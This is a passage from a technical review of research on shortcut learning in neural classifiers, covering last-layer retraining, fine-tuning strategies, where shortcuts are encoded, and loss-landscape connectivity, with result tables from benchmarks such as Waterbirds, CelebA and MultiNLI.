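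*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that retraining the last layer on held-out data gives no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set has the same mix of groups as the training set. According to the paper, some later variants that don't explicitly balance the groups owe their gains mainly to balancing them indirectly, for example by balancing the labels. In CelebA, blond men make up under 1% of the images but about 6% of the blond people, so using equal numbers of blond and dark-haired people raises the share of blond men to about 3%.

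Freezing the extractor also protects it from the small size of the balanced set. When Kirichenko and colleagues reset and retrained more of the network on the balanced held-out data, worst-group accuracy fell:

| Layers retrained from scratch | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last block of layers | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 35.6 | 77.8 |

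The bottom row makes changing more layers look more harmful than it is, because that method discards everything the network had learned, including from ImageNet. Fine-tuning the whole network from the ImageNet weights, on the balanced set alone, reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

The benchmarks above have two or three labels and one known cue. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. To reduce the model's reliance on backgrounds, they used the nine broad classes from *Noise or Signal*, for which images with randomly swapped backgrounds already existed. The original last layer could not serve as the baseline because it was trained on a different set of labels, so they compared new last layers fitted to ordinary photographs with ones fitted to the swapped images.

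The baseline layer scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on objects against random backgrounds. Retraining on swapped images improved both scores, and including ordinary photographs in the training data preserved most of the accuracy on them. But much of the reliance on backgrounds remained. The baseline predicted the background's class instead of the object's on 14.8% of images with random backgrounds, and the retrained layer did so on 11.2%.

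Kirichenko and colleagues' other ImageNet test kept all 1,000 labels and targeted reliance on texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, so they tend to label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Shape bias is the share of such conflicts in which the prediction matches the shape. To increase shape bias, they retrained the last layer on stylised ImageNet, in which an algorithm has repainted every photograph so that its texture no longer reveals the class.

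| | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer retrained on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Whole network trained from scratch on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

The new last layer closed only about a fifth of the gap between the original network and the one trained from scratch. This is probably because the frozen features describe texture much better than shape, so reweighting them has limited effect. Lack of data can't explain the result, since the stylised set contained 1.2 million images.

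### What determines the quality of the features

Given these limits, a developer would want features from which the core feature is easy to decode. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) compared feature extractors by fitting a new last layer to each on balanced held-out data. Since the last layers were all fitted the same way, differences in worst-group accuracy should come from the features.

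Methods designed to prevent shortcuts improved the features very little. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO gave 90.6%. With retrained last layers, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90%. Across all six image and text datasets, none of these methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after the last layer was retrained. Group DRO therefore seems to work mostly by finding a better last layer.

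The choice of network and its pretraining made more difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. The networks with the highest ordinary accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining, except on the X-rays. ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. Weight decay mainly affected the last layer. On CelebA, the network trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

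Their results also weaken the best-known evidence for the original claim. A ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy with just a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after Waterbirds training. So most of the bird features came from ImageNet, and the high score is weak evidence of what a network learns from biased data. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. The dataset's 4,795 images are probably too few for a network to learn bird features from scratch.

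CelebA gives better support. A network trained on it from random weights went from 39.8% to 85.0%, while ImageNet features with no CelebA training reached only 73.1%. The network learned much of the core feature from the biased data, although it had about 163,000 images to learn from.

### Features that respond to both the cue and the core feature

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, which the network had to classify as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. To fill the missing group, they pasted patches into 60 malignant images for retraining and 479 for testing. These are the accuracies in per cent:

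| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues track the group that did worst before retraining, which improved by 21 points. Worst-group performance usually means the performance of whichever group does worst at the time of measurement. After retraining, that group is benign lesions without a patch, so the improvement by this definition is only 13 points.

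Le and colleagues' main objection is that the features kept after retraining may still lead the classifier to reason wrongly, despite its better accuracy. They used activation maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that a feature responds to, and found three types of feature. One type responded to the lesion, another to the patch or the edges of the image, and a third to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero and removed patch-only features, but it kept some of the third type.

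The maps alone don't establish this. They show where a feature responds but not how the prediction would change without the patch, and Le and colleagues say such maps may be inaccurate. A mixed feature is also harmless if another feature cancels the patch's contribution, as the 4a term cancelled the background in x + 4a. The L1 penalty may discourage this cancellation, because it needs an additional non-zero weight, which increases the penalty.

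The accuracies are stronger evidence that the patch still affects the network's predictions. After retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions was 13 points higher for those with patches than for those without. It should have been lower if the network still treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. One possible explanation is that the patches on benign lesions were real, while every patch on a malignant lesion was pasted in, for both retraining and testing. Any visible trace of the pasting would then have given the retrained layer a new cue for malignancy. A cleaner test would add a patch to a lesion of either kind and count how often the prediction changes.

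### Very small balanced sets

The successful experiments used hundreds of balanced examples or more. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried the method with eight images per group, or 32 in total. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on sets of 800 images. In one version of each dataset, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images, so the two rare groups had eight images each. In the other version, the cue was evenly split in one class and strongly skewed in the other, so there was one rare group of eight images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent before and after retraining.

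| Task | Cue | Two rare groups | One rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of background | 1.8 → 4.8 | 12.0 → 50.0 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3 → 34.1 | 1.0 → 1.5 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 38.2 → 35.8 | 40.6 → 41.8 |
| Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour cast from the hospital | 9.2 → 23.0 | 42.1 → 60.5 |

The results vary widely, and even where the method helped, worst-group accuracy reached at most 60.5%. The method did better on a fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the rarest group had 93 training images. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 48.1% to 70.8%, the highest of any method compared.

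The source of the images was a handicap, as well as their small number. To treat all methods alike, Delzer and Bender took the balanced set from the training data. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and there was almost no gradient to change the weights. On the follicles, it classified only 81.6% of the balanced set correctly, which left some error to learn from. Delzer and Bender also continued training the existing last layer without a penalty, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues discarded it and fitted a new one. Fitting a new layer would have avoided the near-zero gradient, but not the difference between memorised and new images.

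In the same study, Bender and colleagues' earlier counterexample-generating method had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine settings. Sidney Bender is an author of both papers, and the method's artificial teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, so it had information that the 32 images lacked. The study is therefore better evidence about how last-layer retraining fails with very few reused images than about which method is best.

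### Generated balanced sets

A developer who lacks a balanced set, or doesn't know the cue, can try to generate a balanced set. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) first use a general-purpose image encoder to sort each class's training images into clusters of similar appearance. They hope that the clusters will reflect the cue, for example by separating waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. They then fine-tune an image generator to produce pictures of a given class and cluster, merge nearly identical clusters, and generate the same number of pictures for each remaining cluster. These pictures serve as the balanced set for retraining the last layer. The full method also adds generated images of rare clusters to the extractor's training data.

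With no information about the cue, the method reached worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, up from 73.2% and 44.6% with ordinary training. These results are about three points below those of Deep Feature Reweighting with real, labelled groups. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the cue is the object they appear with, such as furniture, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 79.1%.

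To test the generated balanced set by itself, Luo and colleagues used extractors trained only on the original data and fitted last layers to either real or generated sets:

| | Real balanced set | Small generated set | Medium generated set | Large generated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| CelebA | 62.8 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 79.5 |
| MetaShift | 69.5 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 73.4 |

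The generated set probably leads on CelebA largely because the baseline is weak. For this comparison, Luo and colleagues left out both the L1 penalty and the averaging over random subsets. Kirichenko and colleagues used both and reached 88.3% on CelebA with real images, higher than the result for any of the generated sets.

The generated sets compare more favourably with real training images, and did better on all three datasets. When Luo and colleagues fitted the last layer to balanced sets of training images, the same size as the large generated sets, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% on Waterbirds, 69.0% on CelebA and 67.9% on MetaShift. This fits the memorisation explanation, since the extractor had not trained on the generated images.

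Retraining on the smallest generated set left the classifier slightly worse than before on MetaShift, and the medium set beat the large one on Waterbirds and CelebA. Finding the best size requires test images with known cues, which a developer in this position doesn't have. Luo and colleagues chose the sizes for their main results in advance, and they used the large set for Waterbirds and CelebA.

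## Changing the features in earlier layers

A new last layer cannot help when the frozen features do not encode the core feature, as with the vehicles in Dominoes, and it helps little when they encode it poorly, as with shape in ImageNet. In both cases, the developer has to change earlier layers. Which layers to change depends partly on where the network encodes the shortcut.

### Where a shortcut sits

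In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each, with the initial layer as the first block, the final linear layer as the sixth, and the remaining layers split among the other four. The shortcut cues were a handwritten digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. The cue did not predict the label in their clean data, but matched it in at least 127 of every 128 images in their most skewed data.

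Comparing a network trained on clean data with one trained on skewed data gives the total damage but not its location. To locate it, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a third, mixed network in parallel, which shares some of its blocks with the clean one. Both start from the same weights, and each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of clean images and make a skewed copy of it.
2. Update the clean network on the clean batch and the mixed network on the skewed copy.
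3. Overwrite the shared blocks of the mixed network with those of the clean network.

The shared blocks therefore learn only from clean data and the other blocks only from skewed data, while all of them adapt to neighbouring blocks as in ordinary training. The reverse version shares blocks with the network trained on skewed data instead.

Suppose we split a network into front blocks and back blocks. Write E(c, s) for the error rate on clean test images when the front learned from clean data and the back from skewed data, and likewise for the other combinations. The total damage then splits in two ways:

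E(s, s) − E(c, c) = [E(s, s) − E(c, s)] + [E(c, s) − E(c, c)]

E(s, s) − E(c, c) = [E(s, s) − E(s, c)] + [E(s, c) − E(c, c)]

The first bracket in the first line is the front's spurious feature encoding, which is the damage that disappears if the front learns from clean data while the back still learns from skewed data. The last bracket in the second line is the front's core feature forgetting, which is the damage that remains even if the back learns from clean data.

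For example, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had an error rate of 4.3% after training on clean data and 25.3% after training on data skewed by the digit cue. The error stayed at about 4% when the extractor was trained on clean data and the last layer on skewed data. It was about 9% when the extractor was trained on skewed data and the last layer on clean data. So the last layer gets little information about the digit from a clean extractor, and if it is trained on clean data, it uses little of what a skewed extractor has learned about the digit.

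No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. With the digit cue, keeping one block of the ResNet-18 clean removed at most 66% of the damage, and skewing one block while the rest learned from clean data caused at most 5% of it. The six blocks' separate shares of encoding add up to 144%, and their shares of forgetting add up to 11%. The blocks evidently interact, and clean blocks can compensate for almost any single skewed one.

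To account for these interactions, Tsoy and Konstantinov extended the front by one block at a time and recorded how much each block added. The table shows the added encoding as a percentage of the total damage for the ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti. DeiT-Ti is a small vision transformer, which relates image patches to one another instead of sliding filters over the image.

| Cue and network | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
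|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, ResNet-18 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Digit, DeiT-Ti | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Background, ResNet-18 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Background, DeiT-Ti | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gender, ResNet-18 | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Gender, DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the cue and deep layers mostly forget the core feature. "Shallow" is relative, since the network encodes gender mainly in the block just before the last layer. The dataset and architecture together account for more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happens.

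Forgetting is much more concentrated. In the fine-tuned networks with the strongest skew, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across all cues and architectures. By definition, this is the share that disappears when only the last layer learns from clean data, which is consistent with the success of last-layer retraining. The remaining 12% to 33% lies in the features. Both figures apply when the clean dataset is as large as the skewed one, but a developer with a small correction set doesn't have that much clean data.

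*SpurAudio* (2026) found a similar pattern in few-shot sound classifiers, which learn a class from one or five recordings, using background sounds as the cue. It tested classification from the output of each stage of a small convolutional network. At every stage, accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower on recordings that broke the background pattern. In a deeper network with five recordings per class, the gap was 5 to 8 points after the first block and about 10 at the end.

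### How full fine-tuning distorts features

If the shortcut is spread over many layers, one remedy is to fine-tune all of them, but Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 how this can damage good features.

Suppose the correct score for a bird is u + z, where u describes its bill and z its feet. The pretrained extractor computes b₁u + b₂z with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is already correct, and a new final layer multiplies this output by a weight v that starts at 0. In every fine-tuning picture, plants hide the feet, so z = 0. Linear probing, which trains only the last layer, brings v to 1, and the score is then correct even when the feet are visible.

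Full fine-tuning changes b₁ and v together. With the squared error and very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1, and training stops when v·b₁ = 1, which gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The score is then right for bills, but b₂ is still 1, so the feet count for only 0.79 of what they should. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features along directions that the new data cover and leaves them unchanged elsewhere, so no single final layer suits both the changed and the unchanged features. Features outside the new data's directions also stayed unchanged during cue-free fine-tuning, which preserved the background's features, but here the same effect gives a useful attribute too little weight.

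They proved that, for a linear network with perfect pretrained features and a random final layer, full fine-tuning has some error outside the covered directions throughout training, while the probe ends with none. Stopping early therefore doesn't eliminate this error.

They tested the prediction on ten shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, or training on black bears and testing on brown ones. In their terms, the fine-tuning data are in-distribution, and "out-of-distribution" describes test images unlike them. For a developer correcting a shortcut, the images at risk would be ordinary ones that the small correction set doesn't represent. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

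| | Images like the fine-tuning data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than the probe on familiar images and, on average, 7 points worse on shifted ones. The probe led by 18 to 24 points on three of the ten shifts and by 3 to 6 on five, and full fine-tuning led on the two where the test images closely resembled the training images. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 to over a million images, so distortion isn't confined to small datasets. But a small set should make distortion more likely because it covers fewer directions.

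The remedy in the bottom row is to train the last layer first and then all the weights together. In the bird example, v would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so the error would be zero and the weights would not change. On a dataset of 17 animal classes, the features moved on average about a seventeenth as far with this order as with full fine-tuning alone.

The same measurements fit another of the theory's predictions less well. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but the linear theory also predicts that the features of wholly uncovered inputs would not move at all.

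With a fixed label set, the classifier already has a last layer, so fine-tuning starts from a random one only if the developer discards the old one. Keeping the old layer should reduce distortion but may not prevent it. The bound that Kumar and colleagues derived depends on how far the starting last layer is from the right one, and a last layer that relies on the background also differs from the right one. Whether the last layer is old or random, fitting it to the correction set before training the earlier layers is a precaution that takes little compute.

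### When the features need to change

Protecting the features makes sense only if they are good. If the extractor mixes a bird's shape with its background, as in the x + 4a example, a method that barely changes the extractor also leaves the shortcut in place.

Kumar and colleagues found a reversal of this kind. With features from MoCo-v2, a method of pretraining without labels, the probe reached 82.2% accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of animal, compared with 77.8% for full fine-tuning. With features from its weaker predecessor, MoCo-v1, full fine-tuning did better, at 71% compared with 66% for the probe. Improving the weaker features mattered more than preserving them. But neither network had been deliberately taught a shortcut, so the comparison concerns general feature quality and only suggests what happens when one core feature is missing.

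Researchers have since studied how a network can learn a missing feature without losing the others. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analysed a network with one hidden layer. The correct output is a sum of m + 1 features, and the network has learned m of them in pretraining. It also has a spare hidden unit whose weight vector has a very small length, α.

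In Boursier and Flammarion's idealised training, the last layer is always optimal for the current features, while the hidden units move slowly. Each hidden unit keeps its length and can only turn, at a rate proportional to one over its length squared. With α = 0.01, the spare unit turns about 10,000 times as fast as a unit of length 1, so it aligns with the missing feature before the others have moved noticeably. They proved that the number of examples this takes grows in proportion to d, the number of input dimensions, however many features the network already has. The same number of examples is not enough for a network that starts from random weights.

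Fitting the last layer once and then training all the layers does not reach zero test error in this setting. The fitted layer adjusts the weights of the known features to compensate for the missing one, and these weights are the wrong starting point once the network can learn the missing feature. This remedy for distortion therefore works less well when the features are incomplete.

The result has limits as a guide to correcting shortcuts. It assumes random Gaussian inputs, perpendicular features and a spare unit, and all the old features remain useful, so there is no cue to discard. A set of order d also may not be small, because d is the number of input values, which is about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

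*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studied an even simpler model, in which the effect of each input is the product of one hidden weight and one output weight. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, training finds the one with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty is smaller for inputs that pretraining gave large weights. The network therefore tends to reuse the inputs it relied on in pretraining. This helps if the new task needs the same inputs, but the network would be just as likely to reuse an unreliable cue, unless the new data contradict it.

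They found a general trade-off between relying on pretraining and learning new features. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers than in the later ones eased this trade-off, so the network could both reuse its features and refine them. The same settings affected how well ResNets generalised on two image datasets, but a developer who receives a finished classifier can no longer choose them. In the model, only the size of the reset output weights can still be chosen, and a large value overwhelms the differences between inputs that pretraining created.

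### Surgical fine-tuning

A developer can tune any one group of layers and freeze the rest. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) called this surgical fine-tuning in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* and proposed a rule for choosing the group. They recommended tuning the first block when the images themselves have changed, for example through blur or noise, and a middle block when the classes contain new subtypes, such as different vegetables. They recommended tuning the last layer when the relation between features and labels has changed, and they included spurious correlations in this category.

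Two simple cases motivate the rule. If every input has been multiplied by an invertible matrix A, changing the first layer from B to BA⁻¹ undoes the multiplication. If the first layer is left unchanged, its features may lose information that no last layer can recover. If every correct output has been multiplied by a constant, multiplying the last layer by the same constant is enough.

Lee and colleagues also constructed a case in which tuning the first layer of a linear network reaches zero error but full fine-tuning never does. Full fine-tuning fails because of feature distortion. It changes the last layer to suit the new inputs, which makes the network's answers worse on old inputs that the small dataset doesn't cover.

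For Waterbirds and CelebA, they fine-tuned biased ResNet-50s on 400 images, 100 from each group. The rows for corrupted pictures and new subtypes use between 1,000 and 1,500 images. Another row uses a version of CIFAR-10 with the order of its ten labels reversed. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Shift | Block favoured by the rule | Before | All layers | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
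| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | First | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| New subtypes (Entity-30) | Middle | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Reversed CIFAR-10 labels | Last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Lee and colleagues describe these as average accuracies on the new distribution. For Waterbirds and CelebA they are more likely worst-group accuracies, since a classifier that used only the cue would still get 50% of a balanced set right. Full fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement on both datasets. Tuning only the best block added another 1.9 points on Waterbirds, which could be chance because each figure has a standard error of 1.2 points. The gain on CelebA was clearer, at 4 points.

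Finding the best block required tuning each one in a separate run and comparing the results on held-out balanced data. Lee and colleagues also tried an automatic method that gives a higher learning rate to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. It did better than full fine-tuning on several other shifts but only matched it on Waterbirds (88.0%) and CelebA (82.2%). The benefit of choosing layers depended on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. On medical images, tuning the best part of a vision transformer beat tuning all of it by 3.3 points with plain gradient descent but by only 0.5 points with AdamW, a common alternative.

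The later findings on where shortcuts are encoded partly support the rule, since the last layer accounted for most of the forgetting with every cue and architecture and is therefore a sensible place to start. But the rule puts all spurious correlations in one category, while Tsoy and Konstantinov found that different blocks encode different ones. In a DeiT-Ti, a developer would look at blocks 2 and 3 to remove the corner digit from the features, and at block 5 to remove gender. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore recommend choosing layers separately for each dataset and architecture.

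They tested whether their measurements could guide the choice by retraining networks on skewed data. In these runs, some blocks learned three times faster or slower, or all but one block was frozen. Slowing the blocks that encoded the most tended to weaken the shortcut, and speeding them up tended to strengthen it. A regression on the measurements and the block's position explained 32% to 54% of the variation in these results, but almost none when they changed the weight decay. These experiments were about preventing a shortcut during biased training. Neither study measured where a network encoded its cue and then tuned that block on a small balanced set, so how well the measurements would guide a correction is unknown.

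### Class balance and network size

The results of full fine-tuning also depend on how often each example appears. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks on the biased benchmarks themselves and compared ways of balancing the classes, which a developer can do without knowing the cue. One way is to discard examples from the larger class until the classes are the same size. The others keep every example and either draw the smaller class more often or give it more weight in the loss.

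LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in CelebA and CivilComments by drawing the smaller class more often or giving it more weight. On both datasets, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training and ended no higher than without balancing. Each blond person in CelebA counted 5.71 times as much as each dark-haired one, and LaBonte's team believes that the networks memorised the few blond men. The team trained the networks until the training loss was almost zero, which for CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. Well-chosen early stopping appeared to reduce the collapse. A developer who repeats a handful of counterexamples many times would run a similar risk.

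Discarding examples avoided the collapse on CelebA, where the rare group belongs to the smaller class and so loses no examples. It did harm on Waterbirds because landbirds on water belong to the larger class. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

On two of the datasets, LaBonte and colleagues got better results with a compromise, discarding part of the larger class and then drawing the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. Worst-group accuracy with this mixture reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments. On CelebA, simple discarding gave the best result, 74.1%. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are far below those from Deep Feature Reweighting, which uses data balanced by cue as well as label. On CivilComments, full fine-tuning with balanced labels beat that method's 70.1%, although the two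 studies trained their networks differently.

Balancing also changed the effect of network size. Earlier experiments without balancing had found that making pretrained networks larger does not harm worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues tested image networks and the text network BERT at several sizes, from 3.4 to 101 million weights overall. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted all their training data and up to 40 among those that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, extra size made little difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, with the largest drops on CivilComments.

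Even with balanced classes, LaBonte and colleagues found that a rare group's features almost always had a larger variance than those of the common group in the same class, measured along the direction in which each group's features varied most. The class with the greatest imbalance usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. More spread-out features are harder to keep on the right side of a linear boundary, which may explain part of the gap, but the correlation doesn't establish that the spread causes the errors.

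## Why fine-tuning often stays close to the old rule

Even in full fine-tuning, the weights often move only a short distance, and the network tends to keep the old rule. Lubana and colleagues study this through the loss landscape, which assigns a loss to every possible setting of a network's weights. For a network with only two weights, the landscape is like a relief map, with the weights as coordinates and the loss as height. Training moves the weights downhill until they reach a low region, or basin. Fine-tuning starts in the basin that pretraining found and often stays there.

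### Paths and barriers

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two trained networks of the same design. The straight path between them is

γ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its two end values. The path has a barrier if the loss somewhere rises above the corresponding blend of the losses at the two ends. The height of the barrier is the largest value of

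L(γ(t)) − [(1 − t)·L(θ₁) + t·L(θ₂)].

The two networks are linearly connected if this height is close to zero. A quadratic path bends towards a third set of weights, θ₁₂:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ₁₂ + t²·θ₂.

Researchers find θ₁₂ by training it on a dataset until the loss is low all along the curve. The same curve may have a high loss on other data.

There can be a barrier between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). With weights (1, −1), it outputs |x|. With weights (−1, 1), it also outputs |x|, because the neurons have only swapped places. Halfway between, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. If the inputs are 1 and −1 and the correct output is |x|, the squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Reordering the neurons of one network removes this barrier, so researchers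 look for a suitable reordering before they conclude that two networks are not linearly connected.

A spare neuron makes a bent path possible. The weights can go from (1, −1, 0) to (0, −1, 1), then to (−1, 0, 1) and finally to (−1, 1, 0), and the network outputs |x| at every point along the way. Lubana and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that, more generally, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions if each layer has at least one more neuron than it needs to fit the data. This holds even if one solution classifies by background and the other by shape.

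They also looked for simple paths between networks trained on images with an added cue and networks trained on the same images without it. They found quadratic low-loss paths but no straight ones, even after reordering neurons. Each quadratic path had a low loss only on the kind of data used to find it, and accuracy changed along the path when they removed or randomised the cue.

### What a barrier implies about the rules

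Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks use different rules if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after their neurons are reordered. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents this as a conjecture.

The converse does not hold, because two linearly connected networks can have different rules, as last-layer retraining shows. When the features are fixed, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so along a straight path it never rises above the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. There is therefore no barrier on any dataset between a classifier and a copy with a new last layer, however much the new layer has changed the rule.

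Even if a fine-tuned network is still linearly connected to the pretrained one, the conjecture does not imply that the network has kept the old rule, because that would require the converse.

Lubana and colleagues' proof for networks with one hidden layer supports a limited version of the converse more than the conjecture itself. It shows that if two networks rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of neurons makes them linearly connected. One attribute is more complex than another if it needs more linear pieces to separate the labels. The proof assumes that both attributes predict the label perfectly and that both networks fit the training data exactly. In simulations with 512 hidden neurons, networks that relied on the same attribute could be linearly connected, and those that relied on attributes of different complexity could not.

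A box in a fixed place is a much simpler attribute than the shape of an animal. For a shortcut of this kind, low loss along the straight line between the fine-tuned weights and the old ones therefore suggests that the old rule may have survived, though only tests that change the cue can confirm it.

### Text classifiers in separate basins

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained image network usually end up in the same basin. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, confirmed this for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on three other image datasets. They found no significant drop in accuracy along the straight paths between the copies' weights.

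Text classifiers can behave differently. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared copies of BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers tested which rule each copy used with sentence pairs designed to defeat particular shortcuts. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a classifier that looks only for shared words would accept it.

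Juneja and colleagues took the five copies that did best on such pairs and the five that did worst. Copies within each set were well connected to one another, but paths between the sets tended to have large barriers. The researchers then grouped all the copies by the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight path between them, using only ordinary test examples, and found two clusters. Copies in the smaller cluster relied on shared words regardless of order. Those in the larger cluster handled word order better but took a different shortcut by accepting any sentence that formed a grammatical unit of the other. They would conclude from "If the dog barked, the cat ran" that the dog barked.

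Classifiers that judge whether two questions mean the same thing split in a similar way. Longer training did not reliably move a copy out of the worse cluster. Some copies near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster, but those near the centre of the worse one moved further in.

This supports a link between basins and rules, though not a strict one. Copies near the boundary had intermediate behaviour, and the clusters also differed in ordinary test accuracy. On straight paths between two copies that relied on shared words, the loss on the difficult pairs was lower in the middle than at the ends, so the basin contained weights that handled these pairs somewhat better than the ones training had found. However, the lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy.

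### How the learning rate affects the outcome

Lubana and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can move an image classifier away from its old rule. They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the box cue in some or all of the images. Then they fine-tuned each network for 100 passes on the original images, which have no box. They varied the initial learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and cut it tenfold after pass 40 and again after pass 80.

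With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the pretrained one on images with the box, and it responded to removed, randomised and misleading boxes much as before. With a large rate, a barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. When every pretraining image had contained the box, even a small rate changed the rule.

The shortcut likely survived because the cue-free images produced almost no gradient on the network's response to the box. When only some pretraining images had the box, the network also had to learn to recognise objects for the rest. It could then improve on cue-free images by refining the object features it had already learned. A shortage of cue-free images can't explain the result, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

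When every pretraining image has the box, the network learns nothing useful about the objects. It has no other rule to use when the box disappears, so its errors are large and fine-tuning has to build new features. This probably overwrites the old response to the box.

A related experiment with only 2,500 cue-free images shows a milder version of this effect. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes rose from 23.6% to 49.6% as the share of pretraining images with the box rose from 60% to 90%. The networks that had depended most on the box kept less of that dependence, though their accuracy on box-free images fell from 75.7% to 67.2%. At a small learning rate, accuracy on randomly placed boxes stayed between 15% and 18%.

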